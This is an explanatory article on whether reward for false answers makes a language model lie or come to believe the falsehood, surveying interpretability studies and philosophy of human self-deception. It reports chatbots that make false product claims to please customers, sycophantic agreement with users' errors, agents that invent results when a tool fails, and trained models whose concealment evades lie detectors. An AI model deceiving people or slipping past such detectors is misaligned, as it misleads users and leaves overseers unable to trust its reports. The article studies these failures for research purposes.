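# Trained self-deception in language models: when reward changes what a model holds true instead of teaching it to lie

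## Lying, error, indifference and self-deception in a language model

Trained self-deception is one possible result of rewarding a language model for false answers. Training changes what the model holds true, so that it also relies on the falsehood it writes. The reward may instead teach the model to lie, which means that it still represents the truth but writes something else. Both models write the same sentence, but looking for a gap between what a model represents and what it writes could expose only the lying model, because the self-deceived one would have no such gap. The term comes from human self-deception, in which people talk themselves into things that suit them. Philosophers still dispute what exactly happens when people do this.

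### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how it does this. The model cuts its input, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of computations called layers then updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it. From the last token's list, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a whole answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

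A language model's weights are settings that training adjusts and that normally stay the same from one prompt to the next afterwards. Its activations are the temporary values that a particular prompt produces in its layers. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) relates weights and activations to an older distinction between standing beliefs and current judgements. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and Chalmers suggests that a network would hold such a standing belief in its weights. A judgement that someone is making at this moment corresponds to activations.

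Training has two phases. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word in passages from a huge body of text, and adjust its weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further for a narrower purpose, such as holding a conversation. The best-known fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and does much of the scoring.

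A program can score a model's answers when it can check them, but its scoring rule need not favour truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), models played a game in which they saw a secret 0 or 1 and reported a value to an ally or a rival. A fixed table gave them 1 point for a true answer to the ally and 1.5 for a false answer to the rival, and took away 2 points for telling the rival the truth. Human raters can also reward falsehood unintentionally, when they like a false answer that they cannot check. Reward pressure is the push towards answers that score well, whether or not they are true.

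To find out what a model represents, researchers often fit a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the model's activations, not the prompt, as input. They record the activations for many statements known to be true or false and adjust the probe until it separates the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the products and classifies the statement as true if the total is high. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

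The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three phones that have a feature the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two phones that lack it 0.6 and 0.1. The probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC near 0 ranks the cases almost perfectly in the wrong order, and flipping its sign would turn a score of 0.1 into 0.9.

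### Four ways to a false "yes"

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a certain phone supports 5G. The chatbot has a product table showing that it doesn't, and the customer has no other source of information. The chatbot is rewarded when the customer is pleased, and a yes would please the customer.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built a simulated shop in which only the chatbot could see the table of product features. A larger language model played the customer and picked the better of two conversations before seeing how any purchase turned out. As training went on, customer satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell, and one chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A second paper by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found that false claims that a product had a feature the table marked as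 missing rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after RLHF. These percentages describe only what the chatbot wrote, and at least four different internal states could produce the same false claim.

The assistant is lying if it reads the "no", represents the phone as lacking 5G, and answers yes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Many philosophers also require an intention to mislead, as does the standard definition cited in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Intention is harder to establish in a chatbot than belief, and the definition without it is enough to separate the four states. Either reward or the prompt can lead a model to lie. If the shop's owner has written "tell customers that every phone has 5G" in the prompt,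 the lie is instructed. Researchers explain instructed lying as a conflict between the answer the model represents as true and the one it has to write.

In an **honest error**, the assistant reads the wrong column of the table, where the neighbouring phone has a "yes". It never represented the truth about this phone, so nothing it represents contradicts its answer. It would have made the same mistake without any reward.

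**Indifference to truth.** The assistant says yes about every phone, and its answer would be the same whatever it believed. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who wrote *On Bullshit*, described human talk of this sort, and Liang and colleagues turned the idea into a number. For each statement they take *p*, the probability that the model gives to its truth in a multiple-choice question, and *y*, which is 1 if the model claims the statement in its answer and 0 if it denies it. With *r* as the correlation between the two, their Bullshit Index is

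BI = 1 − |*r*|

The index is near 0 both for a model whose claims follow its beliefs (*r* near +1) and for one that systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes (*r* near −1), because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. It approaches 1 only when the claims do not depend on the beliefs.

The shop example shows two limits of this measure. An assistant that lies only when the truth is unwelcome also says yes about nearly every phone, so it would score as indifferent on the index. And an assistant that believes its own false answers would score as sincere, just like one that has made an honest mistake.

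**Trained self-deception.** The assistant has come to represent the phone as supporting 5G because saying so earned reward. It would then use that belief even when doing so pleases nobody. For example, it would include the phone in a stock report's list of 5G models and recommend a 5G contract to a buyer who asked whether they needed one. Cooney and colleagues raise the same possibility for a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It may instead have come to believe the claim sincerely, or it may have learned a reflex linking the question to the answer, with no internal sign of asserting a falsehood. The reflex would count as indifference, because no belief drives it.

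The change could also be narrower than a new belief about one phone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a model that learns to give wrong answers whenever a trigger appears. It may know that the answers are false, or training may have led it to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right. Similarly, a shop assistant could keep its knowledge of phones intact but learn to misread tables, taking a "no" as "probably yes" when the customer is eager. In Chalmers's terms, a new belief about the phone would be a change to a standing belief, whereas the misreading would distort a fresh judgement each time.

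| State behind the "yes" | Is the truth represented? | Does it affect the answer? | Did reward produce the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Yes, the model answers against it | Sometimes; a prompt can be enough |
| Honest error | No | No | No |
| Indifference to truth | Often | No | Often, but not necessarily |
| Trained self-deception | No, the falsehood stands in its place | No, the falsehood guides the answer | Yes |

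Honest error and trained self-deception differ mainly in how the false belief arose. Two assistants could hold the same false belief about the same phone, one because it misread a table and the other because customers kept rewarding it for saying so. Examining the finished models might not be enough to tell them apart. Someone would have to know what each model represented before the reward training and what changed during it.

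### What it takes for a model to believe something

Lying, error, indifference and self-deception are all described here in terms of belief. As a working definition, a model believes what it represents as true and uses across tasks. This makes no claim about consciousness. Chalmers similarly avoids the question of whether machines have minds by defining "generalized" attitudes. On his account, a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, which is enough for generalized attitudes.

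Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a still more practical view, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle, in which knowing any two lets an observer guess the third. Animals' desires are fairly clear, so their actions reveal their beliefs. But nobody is sure of a language model's desires. The shop assistant's "yes" is equally consistent with a model that aims to inform and believes the phone has 5G and with one that aims to please and believes it doesn't.

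That ambiguity is a reason to examine the model's internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy.* On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well.
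- *Coherence.* It should respect logic and survive rewording. If "this phone supports 5G" comes out true, "this phone lacks 5G" should come out false.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading it should work for phones, cities and numbers alike.
- *Use.* The model should rely on it in producing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations. If they push the representation from "no 5G" to "5G" and the recommended contract changes to match, the model was using it.

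The accuracy condition applies to a suitable set of questions taken together, so a model with mostly true beliefs can still have a false one about a particular phone. Accuracy alone is also too weak a test of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested published probes that did well on plain factual sentences. When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, so the probes were not detecting truth in general. They also report some weak evidence that current models fail the uniformity condition, since the direction in activation space that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

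They also do not require beliefs to stay stable while training is still changing the weights, so a model can count as having believed one thing about the phone before reward training and the opposite afterwards.

### The view that models believe nothing

Some philosophers and linguists think it is a mistake to apply these terms to language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that every stage of training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to go together. On this view, the shop assistant has no beliefs about phones and cannot deceive itself.

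Herrmann and Levinstein answer that the argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model might likewise represent facts because they help it predict text. Chalmers adds that fine-tuning often rewards true answers directly, though imperfectly. His reply is harder to apply to the shop, where the reward favors false answers over true ones whenever the truth disappoints.

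The sceptic also has evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five basic facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4. They used social pressure and general doubt rather than evidence against the facts. For instance, they got a model to agree that friends trust one another and then insisted, as a friend, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Across the tested models, they found conversations in which the model took back the fact or suspended judgement, although some newer models held out for longer. This shows that such pressure can work, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary conversation would have the same effect. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these facts did not behave like the deep commitments that people protect even when they lose the argument.

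The best evidence on the other side is behavioural. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and most for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models, on a measure that generalises AUROC, and much lower for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. The study also did not train models with rewards for false answers, so it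 leaves open whether one number would still predict the other answers after a model had been rewarded for getting one of them wrong.

Much of the question remains even if the sceptic is right. We can still ask whether a trained model's activations distinguish phones that have 5G from phones that lack it, whether changing that pattern changes the answer, and whether the stock report becomes wrong along with the sales talk. These questions are about information and its effects, so a person who objects to "believes" can read "encodes and uses" instead. Jones and Bergen point out a problem with dropping the distinctions altogether. A definition of deception that covers every false output groups random errors with falsehoods that respond to reward. But if the sceptic is right, we can't call a self-deceived model sincere, or blame it, in the way we might a person.

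### Truth retained, lost or reversed

When a model is rewarded for stating a falsehood, the truth can be retained, lost or reversed inside it. The truth is *retained* if the model still represents it. The assistant tells the customer that the phone has 5G, but its activations still mark the phone as one without 5G. The truth is *lost* if the model no longer represents whether the phone has 5G. Its activations then don't distinguish phones with 5G from phones without it, and nothing in the model supports the "yes". The truth is *reversed* if the model represents the falsehood as true. It then treats the phone as one that has 5G, both with the customer and in the stock report.

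Trained self-deception occurs only when reward reverses what a model holds true. If the model still represents the truth, that rules out a simple version of self-deception but does not prove that the model is lying, since it may be indifferent to the truth and ignore it. A model that no longer represents whether a claim is true has no view of the matter, so in the strict sense it deceives neither itself nor anyone else.

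Reading these outcomes directly from a truth probe's AUROC, with near 1 meaning retained, near 0.5 lost and near 0 reversed, can give the wrong answer. In his game, Jayabahu fitted a probe only on truthful answers to allies. The truth and the answer that the game called for were always the same on those trials, so the probe could not distinguish them. On a model that always deceived rivals, that probe scored almost 0, although a probe fitted on both kinds of trial still recovered the truth.

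A high probe score can also mislead. The secret bit was in the prompt, just as the "no" is in the shop's product table, and a probe may be reading a leftover copy of that word. The copy could survive in the activations of an assistant that treats the phone as a 5G phone in everything it does. Jayabahu therefore limits his finding to what a probe can decode and makes no claim about what the model believes or uses. A model might even represent the truth in one layer and work from the falsehood in another, which is close to the divided mind that some theorists see in human self-deception.

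## How instructed lying works inside a model, and the conflict it depends on

Most of what researchers know about lying in language models comes from models they told to lie. An instruction is easy to add or remove, so they can ask a model the same question twice, once for the truth and once for a lie, and compare its activations. If the model answers correctly when asked for the truth, it probably had the right answer available when it lied. These comparisons suggest that the model first works out the true answer, then combines it with the instruction in its middle layers, and finally shifts its output to a false answer.

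### Where the answer turns

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave an early version of this account. They asked Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements about topics such as cities and animals were true. They used only statements that a smaller model had judged correctly and confidently. Honest prompts could get more than 95% of the answers right, while the best lying prompts often got less than 5%. A model that was confused or guessing would be right about half the time. To be wrong almost every time, a model has to identify the correct answer and give the other one.

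That argument covers an instruction to answer wrongly. A shop owner's instruction to say that every phone has 5G is different, because the chatbot could follow it without checking the product table.

Campbell and colleagues used activation patching to find where the reversal happens. They ran the model on an honest prompt, stored its activations, and pasted some of them into a run on a lying prompt. If the pasted part matters to the lie, the answer should change. They pasted the outputs of attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one token to another. Pasting these outputs from layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Most heads in those layers had no effect. Pasting only the 46 that did, 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83% on scientific facts. With the same heads, accuracy reached only 40% on inventions and 46% on chemical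 elements.

Probe results pointed to the same region. In the early and middle layers, some probes fitted under honest prompts still classified statements with 90% accuracy under lying prompts. After about layer 23, many had very low accuracy, in some cases 10%, so they were labelling true statements false. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then negates the estimate around layers 19 to 23. Their patching result has a weakness, though. An activation copied from an honest run may already contain the correct answer, so it could produce a true answer even if those heads had never reversed anything.

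Later experiments avoided this problem by removing parts of the model without importing anything. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 32 layers, and told it to lie about questions such as the capital of Australia. Before a chat model writes an answer, it processes a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of its own. They decoded the intermediate layers at these tokens as if they were the final output, and found "Sydney" and "Melbourne" there.

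They then blocked the flow of information at different layers to see which steps the lie depended on. The formatting tokens take in the subject of the question, "Australia", at about layer 10, and the words that ask for a lie at about layers 11 and 12. The last token, from which the model produces the first word of its answer, picks up the combined result at about layer 13. Finally, the researchers took questions that the model rarely got wrong by accident but almost always got wrong when told to lie. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero cut lying to roughly the ordinary error rate. Zeroing heads doesn't supply the right answer, so the model must still have been able to produce it.

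In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's internal marking of truth changes from layer to layer. In each layer, they averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. They did this separately for honest and lying prompts and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the honest and lying directions were almost parallel in the early layers, began to separate at about layer 9, and ended up nearly opposite. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction to lie.

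On questions that the model reliably got wrong even without an instruction to lie, the activations separated true from false less clearly, and there was no well-defined direction to rotate. Rotation did appear in an honest task, in which the model had to say whether an object was to another person's left or right. It therefore seems to be a sign that a model is converting one represented answer into another, as both lying on request and taking someone else's point of view require. Yang and colleagues also pasted a few heads from lying runs into honest ones, which changed both the answers and the rotation. They conclude that the two changes have a common cause, but leave open whether the rotation itself produces the lie.

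### Are the facts erased or overridden?

These experiments leave open how much of the truth a model still represents after it processes the instruction. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked each model to label factual statements "True" or "False" under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, accuracy on plain statements fell from 97% to 10% in Llama and from 98% to 16% in Gemma. On sentences containing "not", Gemma was right 44% of the time, which is too close to guessing to count as systematic lying.

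Linear probes, fitted separately for each layer and type of prompt, were trained to predict the answer the prompt called for from the activations of the last token before the answer. Under a deceptive prompt, the correct label for a true statement was therefore "False". The probes predicted well under all three prompts, with accuracy peaking near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

Long and colleagues infer that the instruction to lie does not erase the fact. They argue that if a middle layer separates the two answers under every prompt, the factual signal must still be there, and the deception must arise in later layers, which make the opposite word the most probable. They say that their probes cannot prove this causally, and they did not intervene on the activations.

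The probe results also fit a reversal earlier in the network. Under a deceptive prompt, the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that can predict one can predict the other with its labels swapped. A model that had already turned "true" into "false" by layer 14 would give the same score. Another measurement in the study suggests that much of the change happens in the middle of the network. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many simpler features, to compare the features under different prompts. In Llama, truthful and deceptive prompts diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16, while truthful and neutral prompts stayed close. Huan and colleagues identified nearly the same layers by intervening on the same model. There is therefore stronger evidence that the fact survives than that the change comes late.

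### When nobody asks for a lie

Reward pressure can act on a model that hasn't been told to lie, so it matters whether a similar conflict appears without that instruction. Yang and colleagues gave models roles such as a salesperson trying to maximise commission, without telling them to lie. The rotation across layers still occurred. They had also trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies under explicit instructions. It was 68% accurate in the new setting, where chance is 33%.

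Agreeing with a user's mistake is another kind of uninstructed falsehood. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, contrasts two explanations for it: either the model does not distinguish the user's correct beliefs from incorrect ones ("blind agreement"), or it detects the error and agrees anyway ("registered-but-overridden"). Across twelve openly available models, the heads that responded most to false statements were largely the same as those that responded most to users' wrong opinions. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the models register the error and override it. When Meta revised the later training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%, but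 the shared heads remained. Training can evidently change how often a model defers to a user without removing its signal that the user is wrong.

Instructed and uninstructed deception are not the same inside a model. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found that the activation directions separating deceptive from honest answers in the two cases had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, against 0.01 by chance. Just before the answer began, a probe for uninstructed deception was only 53% accurate, so it was hard to tell from the activations at that point whether the model would deceive.

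In longer tasks, the signal can appear well before the decision. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. They gave agents running on Qwen3-14B tasks with a broken tool or a missing file, and some agents reported the problem while others invented a result. For each run, the researchers identified the first step that revealed whether the agent would report or invent, and trained a detector only on activations from before that step. Its AUROC was 0.89, and a detector that also excluded the last seven steps before that point reached 0.90. Only longer runs have enough earlier steps for the second detector, so the two figures may not cover the same runs. When the researchers counted steps from the start of a run instead, the average AUROC was 0.51 after one step and 0.80 after ten.

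Li and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it works. They steered the runs that their detector flagged towards the average honest run. Of the 216 flagged runs that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 (56%) became honest. Steering also made 13 of the 48 flagged honest runs deceptive.

Their labels record what each agent did, and they caution that the signals are not direct evidence of intent. The labels don't establish belief either, so an agent that had come to believe the missing file existed would still count as deceptive if it said so. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this gap with a benchmark that verifies what a model knows about a customer's entitlements before scoring its false claims. Of the eighteen models tested, some rarely made false claims when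 they had only an incentive to do so, and an explicit instruction substantially increased deception in most.

### The parts of the conflict

To lie on instruction, a model must represent the truth, receive a signal to depart from it, and combine the two. In the question about Australia, the truth is Canberra, the signal is the request for a lie, and the model combines them at the formatting tokens by about layer 13. Two shop chatbots could both falsely tell a customer that a phone supports 5G. One does so because the owner told it to answer wrongly. The other has come to hold the claim true because customers rewarded it for saying so.

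The model's representation of the truth changes most. The self-deceived chatbot still represents whether the phone has 5G and still bases its answer on that representation, but the representation is now wrong.

The signal to depart from the truth may partly remain in a self-deceived chatbot. It can still represent that the customer hopes for a yes, but that hope no longer conflicts with what the chatbot holds true. A lying chatbot has to depart from the truth each time it answers, whether because of the prompt or a habit learned in training. Training has instead changed what the self-deceived chatbot holds true, so it would also say yes to a warehouse clerk who asked the same question and had no interest in the sale.

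The heads that combine truth and signal may be intact in the self-deceived chatbot, which can presumably still lie when asked to. If the owner told it to answer wrongly about this phone, it would start from "has 5G", reverse that, and tell the customer the truth. But when it gives its ordinary "yes", there is nothing to reverse, so switching those heads off should not change the answer.

### Methods that need the conflict

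*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard way to train a lie detector is by **contrasting honest and deceptive prompts**. Researchers compare the model's activations under the two kinds of prompt. Huan and colleagues, for example, derived a lying direction from 200 such pairs. The difference reflects what happens when a model gives an answer other than the one it holds true. The self-deceived chatbot gives the customer the answer it holds true, as it does whenever it answers honestly, so the detector would classify its false "yes" as honest. The detector would be more likely to flag the correct answer, if the chatbot gave it after being told to lie.

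Researchers can look for the truth behind a false answer by comparing a probe's classification of a statement with what the model writes. In Campbell and colleagues' lying model, probes on early and middle layers could still identify a statement as true while the model called it false. In the self-deceived chatbot, an accurate probe's classification matches the answer.

Al Zami and colleagues tested a related method for detecting when a model falsely claims not to know something. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed both sets with the same denials of knowledge, and looked for a difference in the activations. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. This method also depends on the model representing the answer as known, because a model that had come to represent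 it as unknown would be making an honest denial.

**Steering towards honesty** helps only if the model still holds the truth. In a small set of cases where a model had fabricated an answer without being told to, Luikham steered it away from the direction of instructed fabrication. About 97% of the answers became honest, compared with an average of 35% for random vectors. Steering the self-deceived chatbot towards honesty would favour the false claim, because that is what it holds true. The steering might still change its answer, as random vectors sometimes do, but that change would not recover a hidden belief.

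When a detector finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may sincerely hold the falsehood or the detector may have missed a lie. Cooney and colleagues trained models to conceal behaviour that their written reasoning acknowledged. They tested two activation probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities. Median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies produced by prompting. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models, although their written reasoning suggested that what they said still conflicted with what they held true.

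### Could some conflict remain elsewhere?

When training changes one of a model's beliefs, the new belief may still conflict with others. For example, rewarding a chatbot for saying that a phone supports 5G might not change its beliefs about the phone's modem or the networks the phone can join. Those beliefs would still imply that the phone lacks 5G.

Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that trained beliefs spread unevenly. They trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or in other versions a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They then gave the models new tasks where the belief was relevant, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. One base model showed the trained belief in 60% of cases on average and a newer one in 78%. Even a fully consistent model might not use the belief every time, so the remaining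 cases don't all contradict it. But an earlier model, which other researchers had trained to treat the user as female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. None of these models acquired its belief from rewards for false claims, so reward training might spread a belief more widely or less widely.

Holding inconsistent beliefs doesn't by itself create the conflict involved in a lie. People can hold two beliefs that don't fit together without noticing, and they aren't lying when they state one of them. For the chatbot to face a liar's conflict, the facts about the modem would have to be active while it answers and lead it to represent "no 5G", and something else would have to override that and push it towards "yes". If that happens, the chatbot retains the truth and is not fully self-deceived. If it doesn't, the methods above still find nothing in the answer about 5G. To catch the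 inconsistency, someone would have to ask about the modem as well and notice that the answers don't agree.

The harder case is a chatbot that keeps its beliefs about phones but has learned to misread the table when a customer is eager. The table's "no" and the customer's eagerness interact while the chatbot is still interpreting the table, before it has formed any judgement about the phone. Removing the attention heads that carry the eagerness might restore the correct answer, as it would in a chatbot that lies. Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in prompted models. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes within that context, so a statement that contradicts what it says elsewhere may still be honest. Restoring the correct answer by removing heads is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot represented its "yes" as false. Researchers would also need to find "no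 5G" represented as the chatbot's own judgement at some layer before the "yes".

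## Theories and experiments on human self-deception

People can misread evidence much as a chatbot does when it reads a "no" in its product table as "probably yes" for an eager customer. A mother can read one worrying school report after another and still believe her daughter has no learning difficulties. Most people would say she is deceiving herself, but philosophers disagree about what that involves. Two of their disputes bear directly on language models: whether she must know the truth at some level, and whether she must intend to hide it from herself.

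### The two paradoxes

The traditional account models self-deception on deception between two people, with one person in both roles. A car dealer who deceives a buyer knows the gearbox is failing and deliberately gets the buyer to believe it is sound. If the mother deceives herself in the same way, she must know that her daughter has difficulties and deliberately get herself to believe that her daughter has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that this account leads to two paradoxes.

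The *static paradox* concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. A mother who deceives herself about her daughter's difficulties believes, as the deceiver, that her daughter has difficulties and, as the victim, that her daughter has none. Holding both beliefs in full awareness seems impossible. It is easier to imagine if she never considers them together, because someone can hold each of two contradictory beliefs without believing the contradiction itself.

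The *dynamic paradox* concerns how a self-deceiver comes to hold her false belief. She can't carry out a plan to deceive herself without knowing what it is, but knowing it should make it fail, just as a buyer wouldn't fall for a dealer's pitch after hearing the dealer rehearse it.

A few philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible. Others defend the traditional account by describing deception that takes place over time. Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who knowingly writes a false diary entry saying he was brilliant in class. Weeks later, having forgotten the truth, he reads the entry and believes it. Ike deceives himself on purpose without ever holding both beliefs at once. Ordinary self-deception seldom works this way. A scholar can read an accurate list of her article's faults in a rejection letter and believe, as she reads,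 that the article is excellent.

### Davidson's divided mind

The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs and intend to deceive themselves. He avoided the paradoxes by placing a boundary in the mind that only has to keep the conflicting attitudes apart. Other philosophers went further and split the mind into parts that each have their own beliefs, desires and intentions.

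On Davidson's account, the unwelcome belief drives the self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Nazi official who recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil. That recognition gives him his reason to treat the evidence unfairly and persuade himself that he isn't involved. If reward did to a language model what Davidson describes, the model would still represent the truth, and that representation would help steer it towards the falsehood.

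Mele replies that biased thinking doesn't need this kind of supervision. People overestimate how many English words begin with "r", compared with words that have "r" in third place, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. They make this mistake without intending to and without secretly knowing the right answer. Mele argues that a wish can set off the same kind of bias. For example, it may make welcome evidence more vivid, and so easier to remember. The person need not realise that the evidence points the other way.

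Davidson's defenders can still say that something has to explain why the official avoids exactly the evidence that would expose him. But even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional mostly agree that a theory shouldn't divide the mind in ways that no other human behaviour requires.

### Do self-deceivers hold both beliefs?

Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show experimentally that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs. They played people recordings of voices, including their own. Some listeners said that their own voice was someone else's, while their skin showed the electrical response that usually accompanies recognising one's own voice. Gur and Sackeim took the denial as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of the opposite belief, which the listener was unaware of holding.

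Mele doubts that the skin response shows a belief, because the body might react to a voice that the person has not recognised, even unconsciously. Another team found similar responses when people heard the voices of acquaintances, so the response may only show that a voice was familiar. Truth probes in language models may likewise detect something other than belief.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, once before exercise and once after. Before the second attempt, according to the Stanford University News Service, they told one group that people with the healthier of two heart types can tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told another group the opposite. Changing how long they stayed in could change the evidence about their heart type but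 not the type itself. Most students still shifted in the direction they believed was healthy, and most denied having tried to.

According to a popular account by Dinámicas Grupales, nine students admitted that they had tried to influence their result, and only 20% of them concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with 60% of those who denied trying. Denial apparently let students treat a result they had influenced as evidence about their hearts. But 20% of nine is only about two people, and different answers from three of those nine would have almost closed the gap.

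Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many deniers believed they hadn't tried to shift their tolerance but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that the deniers were sincere and that their wish for a healthy heart influenced them, but he finds the hidden second belief unnecessary. He thinks the shift can be explained by that wish and the students' belief that lasting longer, or giving up sooner, would be a good sign. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but thinks she simply wants to be a lawyer. Her wish for their love can drive her choice even if she doesn't believe, at any level, that it does.

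Other researchers later found the same combination of shifting and denial. In the first experiment of *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when doing so would be a good sign for the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. The proposed explanation is that people divide their confidence between two possible causes, a free choice and something outside their control, and shift some of it towards whichever cause suits them. On this view, a woman only has to be unsure whether she tried and give the flattering explanation too much weight, without fully believing both that she tried and that she didn't.

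Mele claims only that nobody has shown a case of ordinary self-deception that requires contradictory beliefs, not that such beliefs are impossible. The experiments support this more modest claim.

### Mele's account: bias without a plan

Mele describes several ways in which a wish can lead someone to a false belief without that person first believing the truth and then setting out to replace it. Don wants his rejected paper to be good, so he decides that the referees misunderstood it. Sid wants Roz to love him, so when she refuses to date him and mentions her boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. A wife turns her attention elsewhere whenever she begins to suspect an affair. A historian searches for passages showing that Plato shared her view and misses obvious ones showing that he didn't.

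Mele turns these examples into a set of conditions. If all of them hold, a person is self-deceived in coming to believe a claim, *p*:

1. The belief that *p* is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on *p*, or seems to, in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief by an ordinary route, without some freak chain of events in between.
4. The evidence that the person has at the time supports not-*p* better than it supports *p*.

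Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, added two more in response to critics:

5. The person consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that *p* is false.
6. The person reaches the belief by what seems to be careful, critical reasoning, and is wrong to think that the reasoning was properly directed.

Mele proposes that meeting all of these conditions is enough for self-deception, but a case that fails one may still count. He doubts, for example, that the fourth is always necessary. If the historian searched so selectively that the passages she collected really did favour her view of Plato, Mele would still call her self-deceived.

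The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who thinks self-deception is intentional, raised the problem that wishes usually don't distort beliefs. Before Don submitted his paper, he kept looking for faults in it, even though he may have wanted it to be ready for publication just as much as he later wanted the rejection to be mistaken. Bermúdez's explanation is that people intend to deceive themselves only in some cases.

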